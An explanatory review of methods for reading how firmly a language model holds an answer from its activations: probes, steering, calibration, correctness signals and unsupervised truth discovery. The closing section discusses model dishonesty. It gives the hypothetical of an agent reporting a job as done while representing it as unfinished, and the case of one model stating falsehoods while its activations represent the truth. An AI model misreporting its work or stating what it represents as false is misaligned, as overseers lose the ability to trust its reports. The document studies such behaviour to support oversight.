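# Reading how firmly a language model holds an answer, value or plan from its activations

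## What it means to hold an answer firmly, and how activations are read

A large language model writes its text one small piece at a time, and before each piece it computes many internal numbers, called activations. These often carry information about what the model will answer or do before its text shows it. Whether they also show how firmly the model holds the answer, and how early, is a separate question. It matters in practice because a model's own statement of its confidence is only more text, and people who oversee models would like a check that does not depend on it. The word "firmly" can refer to several quantities, which do not necessarily rise and fall together.

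Suppose someone asks a model whether 2,047 is prime, and the model writes a few lines of working and answers yes. The answer is wrong, because 2,047 is 23 × 89, but the mistake is easy to make. The number equals 2¹¹ − 1, and the earlier numbers of that form with a prime exponent (3, 7, 31 and 127) are all prime. How firmly does the model hold that answer?

### Five ways to take the question

How firmly a model holds an answer could mean how likely the answer is to be correct. Any single answer is either right or wrong, so this likelihood has to be the share of right answers among all those the model gives when its activations are similar. Information in the activations about this share is a correctness signal.

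One could also mean the model's preference at this moment, whatever the truth. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.88 as its next word and "no" 0.12, it prefers yes by a certain margin, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, write as a difference of logarithms:

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text so far}) - \log P(\text{no} \mid \text{text so far})$$

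Here δ is about 2. A margin of 0 is an even split, and 4.6 is roughly 99 to 1. A model can say yes in several ways, so Zhang and colleagues list wordings for each answer and add their probabilities before taking the logarithm. The margin therefore depends somewhat on the list, and they decline to call it the model's belief in any wider sense.

A margin describes only one moment, so a model may lean towards "no" by a wide margin halfway through its working and later switch. The leading answer is stable if it will still lead when the model states its answer. The settling point is the earliest position after which the leading answer no longer changes, and the lead is the number of tokens from there to the stated answer.

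Readiness is the model's disposition to submit its yes when it could say "I don't know". Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, measures it in two phases. The model first answers and rates its confidence, without being told about the second phase. Later it sees its own answer again and either passes it on to an imaginary user or abstains. Readiness can change while the margin stays the same. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses ten. At 88 to 12, the expected gain from answering is 0.88 − 1.2 = −0.32, so a model that maximizes expected points should abstain, even though it still prefers yes by the same margin of 2.

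Firmness is how much contrary pressure it takes to make the model change its answer. If the model says that 2047 is prime, the user might ask "Are you sure?", then claim to be a mathematician, then produce the factors 23 and 89. A model that changes its answer at the first challenge has little firmness, while one that still says yes after seeing the factors has a great deal, which is undesirable because the factors prove it wrong. *Certainty robustness* (2026) lists four possible outcomes after a bare "Are you sure?": the model may keep or abandon a right answer, or correct or repeat a wrong one.

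An answer is stable if it holds while the model writes without interference, and firm if it also holds when challenged, so an answer that led from the first line can still collapse at the first challenge. Firmness also differs from probability. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) imagine a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The Oslo belief is more fragile, but its probability alone doesn't show this. Their proposed measure supposes, one at a time, that each other statement the model does not reject is true, and calculates how often the belief stays above a threshold. A belief that survives 34 out of 40 such suppositions scores 0.85. The score measures support from the model's other beliefs, which is probably a good part of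 firmness, but it leaves out plain deference to an insistent user.

Margin, stability, readiness and firmness all describe the model, and we call them collectively "commitment strength". Likely correctness also depends on the world, so all four can be high when the answer is wrong. In the 2,047 example, the model could prefer "yes" by a margin of 5 from its first line onwards, submit that answer at once and defend it against every objection, even though the correct answer is "no".

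### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the two parts of each layer. The attention part updates the vector at one position with information from that position and earlier ones, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time.

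Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector rather than overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) prefer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* because the vector is the sum of the original token's vector and the output of every layer so far. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the newest position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing each result by the total. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

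Most work on confidence uses activations from the residual stream. The vector at token $t$ after layer $\ell$ is usually written $h_t^{(\ell)}$. A fairly small model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers produces about 65 million numbers over 500 tokens of text.

Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at the last token of the question does not depend on the text of the answer. This makes early reading possible. If the answer can be predicted from that vector, it has been predicted before the model writes any of it.

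A single entry of the vector usually means little. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the layers to match without changing the model's behaviour, so the individual axes are not special. Researchers look for directions instead. To read a vector $h$ along a direction $w$, they multiply the matching entries and add the products, which gives a number, $w^\top h$. If that number rises and falls with some measure of confidence, $w$ is a confidence direction.

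### How to train and test a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's activations and leaves the model unchanged. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the model and the probe as two separate functions. The model maps a text to an output, and the probe maps the model's intermediate vectors to a property of interest.

To build one for the prime-number case, a researcher would collect a few thousand yes/no questions with known answers and let the model answer them all. Each answer gets a label $y$, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The researcher also records the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, say layer 20 at the last token of the question. A logistic probe then has the form

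$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)]$. For an answer that was right, a probe output of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an output of 0.1 costs 2.3. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, use a probe of this kind without the offset, and train a fresh one for every pairing of layer and token position they examine.

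The other common method needs no training. One averages the activations of each group and subtracts:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Here $\mu^+$ is the mean vector over the examples with label 1 and $\mu^-$ is the mean over those with label 0. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) turns this difference-of-means direction into a "mass-mean" probe by centring the data and taking $\sigma(\theta^\top h)$ as the output.

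The difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions from the same data. Suppose each vector has two entries, and right answers average (3, 3) while wrong answers average (1, 1). The difference of means is (2, 2). Suppose also that the entries vary independently within each group, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 4. The second entry is then a poorer guide to which group a vector belongs to, so a good classifier gives it less weight. Dividing each entry of the difference by its variance gives (2, 0.5), which is called Fisher's linear discriminant. If both groups are normally distributed with these variances, logistic regression also approaches this direction, given enough data.

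A probe's labels determine which of the five quantities it reads, and the same vectors can be used for all five. Labels for whether the answer was right give a probe for the correctness signal, labels for whether the model submitted the answer give one for readiness, and labels for whether the model kept its answer after a challenge give one aimed at firmness. A margin is a number, so the researcher fits a regression instead of a classifier. Much of the confusion about "confidence probes" comes from overlooking the choice of labels.

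A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. With thousands of weights and a modest number of examples, it can memorise, so it must be tested on questions that were not in its training data, with all answers to the same question kept on one side of the split. Belinkov describes a further control, introduced by Hewitt and Liang, which retrains the probe on randomly shuffled labels and subtracts the resulting accuracy from the original. A probe that reaches 88 per cent on real labels and 80 per cent on random ones owes most of its success to its capacity to memorise. Even with a clean split, a probe can detect something that only correlates with correctness. If the questions the model gets right happen to be the short ones, the probe can appear to detect correctness when it is detecting length. Testing on another subject or style of question exposes some of these cases, which is why *Probing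 and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) bases its conclusions on data unlike the training set.

The probe described so far reads one token. A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer, can contain thousands, and the informative ones can be anywhere in it. Pooling combines the vectors from many tokens into one summary. Mean pooling averages them. Attention pooling weights them, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) stresses that it learns the weights from the activations themselves, so a few informative tokens can outweigh a long stretch of filler. Covariance pooling records which features rise and fall together across the text, which an average doesn't capture. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses all three methods.

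### Forced answering and steering

Researchers can also find out which answer a model prefers midway through its reasoning by using forced answering, as described in *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The researcher cuts the reasoning trace at some point, appends a prompt that calls for the final answer at once, and applies a softmax to the logits of the permitted answers only. If "yes" has a logit of 3.1 and "no" has a logit of 1.1, the margin is again 2, and the softmax gives probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent. Repeating this at every paragraph of the trace gives a curve of the model's preference over time.

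Zhang and colleagues note that letting a model continue from the cut is useless if it always picks its most probable token, because it will reproduce the text it wrote before, including the final answer. Forced answering avoids this problem and shows what the model would answer if stopped there. But the added prompt is new input, and the model runs through all its layers several more times before it answers. A probe on the activations at the cut requires no such extra computation by the model, so the two methods can disagree without either being faulty.

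Steering changes the activations while the model runs and watches what happens to its behaviour. In the formula that Esakkiraja and colleagues use,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

the vector $v$ is often a difference of means and the number α sets the strength and sign of the push. In the two-entry example, adding (2, 2) to the average wrong-answer vector (1, 1) lands exactly on the average right-answer vector (3, 3). Bajwa and Poesio scale every direction so that α = 1 closes this gap between the groups as measured along that direction, which lets them compare directions of different lengths.

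A large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes, often into nonsense. Steering experiments therefore need to compare the chosen direction with a random one of similar strength, and to limit unintended changes to the model's behavior. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) sets that limit by comparing directions only at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on unrelated, neutral sentences by the same amount.

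### Ranking and calibration

A confidence readout can be used to rank answers correctly and, as a separate task, to give each answer an accurate confidence score.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, all but 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Interpreting an AUROC requires knowing what counts as positive, because 0.83 for "was right" and 0.83 for "survived a challenge" are findings about different quantities.

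Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. In the standard illustration from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 gets 80 of them right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

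$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.1.

The Brier score, which uses no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 when the answer is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, so one answer of each kind gives a Brier score of 0.41. The measure comes from weather forecasting. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that its original form ranged from 0 to 2 for yes/no outcomes, compared with 0 to 1 for the form used here.

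A score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, a probe that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one ranks them perfectly, but none of the answers it scores at 0.95 are right. A probe that gives 0.5 to every answer is calibrated on this set but can't rank the answers at all.

| Probe output | AUROC | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier score |
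|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 if right, 0.95 if wrong | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The first probe separates right answers from wrong ones without error, but anyone who took its numbers at face value would trust answers that are wrong half the time. The second probe has no calibration error but is useless. It still gets a better Brier score, which is a fair measure of the raw numbers but a poor measure of the information they contain.

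Rescaling the scores can fix the first probe but not the second, because a rescaling that keeps the scores in order doesn't change AUROC. The rescaling can be fitted afterwards on a separate set of answers. Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single fitted number. For a yes/no score, this can move 0.95 towards 0.5 but never below it, so the first probe would need Platt scaling, which also fits an offset.

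### Information a probe can read and information the model uses

None of these scores shows that the model uses the information the probe finds. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing the block letters of a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but that would not mean the pond represents the word.

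A model's activations contain a lot of information that doesn't affect its output. While the model works on 2,047, for example, a probe could probably read from the residual stream that the question is in English and that the number has four digits, but the model's "yes" may depend on neither. To show that the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information, hold the rest as steady as possible and see whether the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decodability is Not Causality* that inspecting a probe's weights cannot replace this intervention.

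The two-entry example shows why a probe that classifies well may steer the model poorly. The best reading direction was (2, 0.5) because the second entry is noisy, but the groups differ by 2 in both entries. Adding (2, 0.5) to the activations moves the first entry the whole way from the wrong-answer average to the right-answer average, but the second only a quarter of the way. If the model's later layers rely on the second entry, this will have little effect. Sadeghi and Becker give the general version of this argument and treat finding the best direction for reading and finding the best direction for steering as separate problems.

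Interventions can also be hard to interpret. If steering along a direction changes an answer, that direction can affect the answer, but strong steering may produce activations that never occur in ordinary use. The model may also keep the same information somewhere else, which could explain why steering sometimes changes nothing.

Reading activations is enough for some purposes, such as predicting which answers a model will drop when challenged. Any reliable sign will do for this, even one that doesn't affect the model's behavior. But a probe meant to measure firmness might instead measure how obscure the topic is. It would predict well as long as obscure topics and weakly held answers went together. It could fail on 2,047, an obscure number about which the model firmly holds a wrong answer.

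## Signals that an answer is likely to be correct

A calibration probe, like the one in the prime-number example, is trained to predict from a model's activations whether the model's answer will be right. Because it is trained to predict correctness, any information it gives about commitment strength is incidental.

Work on these signals goes back to two papers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would know the answer. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to detect whether a finished statement was false. Later work does both and tends to call both "confidence", although activations could work well for judging finished statements and poorly for making predictions about answers the model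 hasn't written yet.

Kadavath and colleagues used proprietary models and released no code. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran a similar forecast on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between the mean activation at the last token of questions it went on to answer correctly and the mean for questions it went on to get wrong. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, this direction separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83. Just 160 questions are enough to find a usable direction.

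### Accuracy and stated confidence

A single attempt is a noisy measure of how likely a model is to answer a question correctly. If the model gets the question right 64 per cent of the time, one attempt still gives a label of 1 or 0. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, therefore run each question 50 times with different random seeds and use the share of right answers as the target. They then fit a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict this share from the activations at the end of a prompt that doesn't mention confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of their three models, the predictions correlate at 0.80 with the actual success rate, so they separate fairly easy questions from very easy ones as well as right answers from wrong ones.

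Stated confidence gets its own prompt, with which the model only rates from 0 to 100 how sure it is that it could solve the problem. To find a direction that moves this rating, Miao and Ungar attach notes to the prompt that push the model towards various levels of confidence, which gives 11 versions of each question. For each question $q$ they average the activations from versions rated above 75, subtract the average from versions rated below 25, and then average the differences over all questions:

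$$v = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(\bar h_q^{\,\text{high}} - \bar h_q^{\,\text{low}}\right)$$

Each subtraction stays within one question, so the question's topic and difficulty cancel. The effect of the notes remains because they distinguish the high versions from the low ones, so the vector may partly encode an instruction to sound confident. On competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B states an average confidence of 45, and steering with the vector can lower this to 18 or raise it to 86. A vector built only from mathematics also shifts the ratings on trivia, though by much less in Qwen2.5-7B.

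Miao and Ungar compare the weights of a probe for accuracy with those of a probe for stated confidence. They measure the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine stays below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so the two sets of weights are nearly unrelated. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when it states a confidence.

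The cosine alone can't establish that conclusion, because probes with perpendicular weights can still give matching outputs. Suppose two entries of the activation vector always rise and fall together, and each probe reads only one of them. Their weights are perpendicular, yet their outputs agree perfectly. Behaviour gives better evidence. The stated ratings have an expected calibration error of 0.15 to 0.36 on competition mathematics, while the accuracy probe tracks the success rate well.

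Directions computed as differences of means also give less clear results than the probe weights. When the model only rates its confidence, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions reaches +0.26. When one prompt calls for both a rating and a solution, it falls as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this reversal "reasoning contamination", but their combined prompt puts the rating before the solution, and they record the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem seems to be enough to cause the reversal.

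The final step connects the two directions. The accuracy probe sets a target for each question, and steering pushes the model's stated confidence towards it. This cuts the calibration error from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen. The main comparison leaves out the simpler option of printing the probe's own number, so it is hard to tell whether the steering adds anything.

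### The shape of the signal

A single direction could be a crude summary of something more complicated. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine this in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main dataset is TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with right and wrong answers. They feed these answers to the model and probe the last token, so the probes classify supplied answers as right or wrong. AUROC ranges from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.97.

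The signal lies in only a few directions. Cho and colleagues keep the directions that vary most with the labels and count how many a probe needs. On every model, the probe does best with two to eight directions and gets worse with more. In GPT-2, the smallest model, AUROC falls from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32, because the additional ones mostly add noise. A single direction comes close to the best result, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.95 in the largest model.

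Inside this small space a trained classifier is hardly necessary. If $\mu_c$ is the mean of the correct answers and $\mu_i$ the mean of the incorrect ones, the distances to the two means give a score

$$\text{conf}(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert} + e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert}}$$

A rule that scores an answer by its distances from the correct and incorrect means comes within 0.02 AUROC of the trained probe. For example, an answer at distance 1 from the correct mean and 3 from the incorrect mean scores 0.88. Using two or three means per class instead of one makes the rule slightly worse, so correct and incorrect answers each seem to form a single cluster, with the two clusters differing mostly by a shift.

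The direction also has some effect on what models write. Steering Qwen2-7B along it changes the error rate on unseen TruthfulQA questions from 61 per cent at one extreme to 52 per cent at the other, while random directions change it by less than one percentage point. The model still gets about half the questions wrong even at the better extreme, so steering does not make it reliable.

### Before and after solving

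Predictions of whether a model will answer correctly should be better once it has worked out an answer than when they are based on the question alone. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) measures this improvement in five open models of roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters, using nine datasets. One probe reads the activations before the model solves the problem, and another reads them afterwards. The table gives the average AUROC of each, and of a third probe explained below.

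| Questions | Before solving | Before solving, distilled | After solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Solving the problem adds between 0.03 and 0.09, which is less than one might expect, and costs more than twice as much computation. Kale's distilled probe gets part of the gain without the cost. Its training target is the output $t_i$ of the after-solving probe, and it learns to predict this from the earlier activations $h_{\text{pre},i}$ by minimizing

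$$\sum_i \bigl(D(h_{\text{pre},i}) - t_i\bigr)^2$$

The distilled probe $D$ reads only activations from before the solution, so the information behind any gain over the ordinary early probe was already in those activations. The gain probably comes from the training labels, because a target of 0.7 is more informative than a target of 1. Miao and Ungar sampled 50 times for the same reason. By these averages, better labels close more than half of the gap between the early and late probes. The solution itself probably adds little that a linear probe can read.

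### Do activations beat the visible text?

Activations are useful here only if they predict whether an answer will be right better than a person or program could from the question and the model's text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how a probe can score well without meeting this standard. If a test mixes easy questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends, the probe can do well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. To control for this, researchers can train a second classifier on plain features of the question, such as its year, subject, length and keywords, and credit the probe only with any improvement over that classifier.

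The most careful comparison so far comes from Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. A looped model runs its stack of layers several times for each token, in this case four. Kirin gives it synthetic logic puzzles and reads the activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, keeping only attempts that have not yet stated an answer. Several rivals get the same puzzles:

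| What predicts correctness | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.552 |
| Word counts in the question and the 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Length of the question and depth of the proof | 0.686 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.770 |

The probe looks excellent compared with token probabilities and still good compared with word counts. But DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin trained to classify the visible text, does as well as the probe, since the 0.012 difference between them is far inside the margin of error. DeBERTa's result is fragile, though. Some attempts state more than one answer, and when Kirin marks the first instead of the last, DeBERTa drops to 0.523 while the probe stays at 0.777. The probe may be using information that is also in the text but is easier to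 find in the activations.

Other comparisons of probes with visible text give mixed results. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, find that ten features of the visible answer match or beat probes when models generate text in the ordinary way. In one pooled test in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a rule based on length alone beat two probes in all 20 runs. By contrast, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, report 0.84 for a probe on the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.64 for word counts. However, word counts are a weak baseline, as Kirin's table shows.

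Activations have their clearest advantage on unfamiliar material. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a classifier on OpenAI's text embeddings, which are vectors that summarize a question's meaning and contain no information about the model being tested. On trivia, this classifier beats the activation direction for five of the six models. When the researchers test both on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" without retraining, the direction scores between 0.78 and 0.86 and the embedding classifier between 0.34 and 0.53. The classifier had apparently learned which trivia topics are hard, which doesn't help it with sums.

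### Two attempts at the same problem

The main reason to distrust a high AUROC is that the probe may be detecting only difficulty. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so such a probe will appear to detect correctness. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning, on 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B solves 85.1 per cent of the easy problems and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones.

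Consider a score that records only whether a problem is in the easy or the hard group. About 73 per cent of the right answers are to easy problems, and 82 per cent of the wrong answers are to hard ones. For a score with two values, AUROC is the average of these two shares:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{0.73 + 0.82}{2} \approx 0.77$$

So someone who knows nothing about the model's reasoning could get most of the way from 0.5 to 0.84. David's probe gets 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group. Difficulty still varies within each group, and some solutions may have counted as failures because the 512-token generation limit cut them off.

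A within-problem comparison removes difficulty as a confound. The researcher samples several attempts at one problem, picks a right one and a wrong one, and checks whether the probe scores the right one higher. Both attempts have the same topic, wording and difficulty, so a probe that detects only difficulty does no better than chance, which is 50 per cent.

Kirin's probe passes this test on a second set of puzzles, where it scores the right attempt higher in 74 per cent of 73 pairs. A word-count reader does so in 75 per cent, so the text again predicts correctness just as well. In most pairs the wrong attempt states its answer sooner. The probe is right in 76 per cent of those pairs and only 52 per cent of the others. This suggests that the probe, and perhaps the word-count reader, detects when an attempt is heading for an early answer, and that early answers to these puzzles are often wrong.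 On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe scores the right attempt higher in 53 per cent of pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance.

Results on program code are similar. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which revise a partly masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. When comparing attempts at the same programming task, the paper's probe on DiffuCoder-7B reaches an AUROC of 0.842, against 0.838 for a simple measure of how sure the model is of each token. In Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, the model's own token probabilities do better than the probe, 0.703 to 0.677. The DiffuCoder comparison covers only 19 problems, because the method needs problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Style is unlikely to explain the signal, because the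 DiffuCoder probe still separates working from broken programs, at 0.67 to 0.69, when the difference is a small edit such as `<` changed to `<=`.

This test doesn't work for probes that read only the question, because they give every attempt at it the same score. For these probes, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different control, which predicts whether one model will be right from the activations of another model that has read the same question. If the second model's activations predict this as well as the first model's own, the prediction can't depend on anything private to the first.

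In most of Ashuach and colleagues' comparisons, a second model's activations predict whether the first model is correct as well as the first model's own activations do. But three models of similar size are right and wrong on largely the same questions, agreeing on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones, which could hide a signal specific to one model. Ashuach and colleagues therefore look separately at questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. On these, a model's own activations have a consistent but modest advantage of roughly 5 per cent for factual questions and no advantage for mathematics. This is probably the best evidence that some of the correctness signal comes from the model rather than the question, but it applies only to facts.

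### Transfer to new tasks, and the trouble with mathematics

A probe that works only on questions like those it was trained on is of limited use, since nobody knows in advance what users will ask. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the direction they found on trivia and apply it unchanged to other tasks. It scores between 0.68 and 0.88 on birth years and on which country a city belongs to, and between 0.59 and 0.77 on Olympic gold medals. On GSM8K it scores between 0.50 and 0.60, close to guessing. A direction trained on GSM8K does reasonably well there, so GSM8K has a signal along a different direction.

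Cho and colleagues find the same mismatch even among datasets without mathematics. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA average between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. They score well below 0.5 on a fourth, although a probe trained on that dataset reaches 0.99. Probes trained on several datasets and tested on one left out average between 0.73 and 0.91 in the study's five instruction-tuned models. Kale's distilled probes also carry over from one factual dataset to another, but much less well from facts to mathematics.

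Mathematics is probably harder because of when the model does the work, not because it involves numbers, since the trivia direction works on simple sums. A model can retrieve a birth year while it reads the question, so the activations at the question's last token should already show whether it has found one. Consistent with this, Ashuach and colleagues find that the private advantage on facts grows from the early-to-middle layers onwards. The answer to a six-step problem depends on steps the model has not yet taken, so the activations at that token would not show a mistake it later makes in the fourth step.

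Lugoloobi and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They train probes on mathematics directly, which avoids the transfer problem, and vary how long the model GPT-OSS-20B reasons. As reasoning effort goes from low to high, accuracy rises from 87 to 92 per cent and the probe's AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.64. The AUROC of predictions from word counts also falls, from 0.68 to 0.58, so the outcome becomes harder to predict from the question with either method. But replacing the linear probe with a small neural network brings the AUROC back to 0.76, so the activations still contain some information that the linear probe misses.

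Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Kale's probes still score only 0.668 in mathematics after the model has finished. If the model fails to distinguish a wrong step from a right one, its activations may look similar for both.

### Firm and wrong

The correctness signal and commitment strength can conflict, most obviously on misconceptions. Cho and colleagues compare their activation-based score with P(True), the probability a model gives to an answer being true when prompted to judge it. In Qwen2-7B, P(True) does about as well as the activations on three ordinary datasets. On TruthfulQA it scores 0.48, no better than guessing, against 0.93 for the activations. The model's output favours popular errors as strongly as truths, but a probe trained on the right labels can still tell them apart. The probe is therefore the better measure of whether an answer is right here, even though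 P(True) better reflects what the model prefers.

Firm errors are not always due to missing knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examines questions that a model can answer correctly but gets wrong under a different prompt. A substantial share of these wrong answers have high probability and vary little in meaning between samples. *HACK* (2025) defines such errors by three conditions: the model has the knowledge to answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer to a naturally worded prompt, and its certainty in that answer exceeds a threshold. Stated confidence does not reliably identify these errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), one configuration of a DeepSeek model reports nearly the same average confidence for its wrong answers as for right ones.

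Signals of correctness partly overlap with signals of readiness to answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues find that questions a model answers with "I don't know" lie at the far negative end of their correctness direction, beyond the questions it answers incorrectly. But a question about when A. A. Milne was born scores high on the same direction, even though Mistral 7B answers 1892 instead of 1882.

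A low correctness score also doesn't mean an answer will be easy to change. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) use a probe to find reasoning that is likely to fail, then have the model ask a question about it, receive a reply and rewrite the doubtful step. The probe's predictions match success rates fairly well, with Brier scores of 0.12 to 0.16, but the interventions spoil right answers as often as they correct wrong ones. Whether an intervention succeeds depends largely on how consistently the model gives the same answer without it, and a calibration probe isn't trained on labels for that consistency.

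## Knowledge that a model holds but does not state

A model holds knowledge it does not state when its activations contain information that favours the right answer over the alternatives, but its text doesn't reflect that information. A probe's rating of the model's answer as probably wrong is not enough to establish this, because the activations may show only that the model is guessing and contain nothing about what the right answer is.

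The gap between what a model holds and what it states can arise in different ways. The model may have a fact but fail to produce it, like a person with a name on the tip of their tongue. It may state something that it represents as false, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) call dishonesty in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. A worrying example would be an agent that reports a job as done while its activations represent it as unfinished. Or the model's written reasons may all be true but omit the evidence that affected its answer.

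### Searching for truth without labels

People can only label statements they are able to check, so a probe trained on human labels may learn what people believe instead of what the model represents as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to replace the labels with logic. Their method writes each yes/no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the activations for both versions. Exactly one version is true. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so the method subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version and does the same for "No". A probe then turns the two vectors into probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimizes

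$$\bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards 0. If the probe gives 0.9 to "2,047 is prime" and 0.2 to its negation, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

This probe answers 71.2 per cent of questions correctly on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own outputs, after an adjustment that balances the two answers, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to induce more mistakes. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's rose from 82.1 to 83.8. UnifiedQA seems to have stated falsehoods while still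 representing the truth, but the prompt did not mislead most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from one model.

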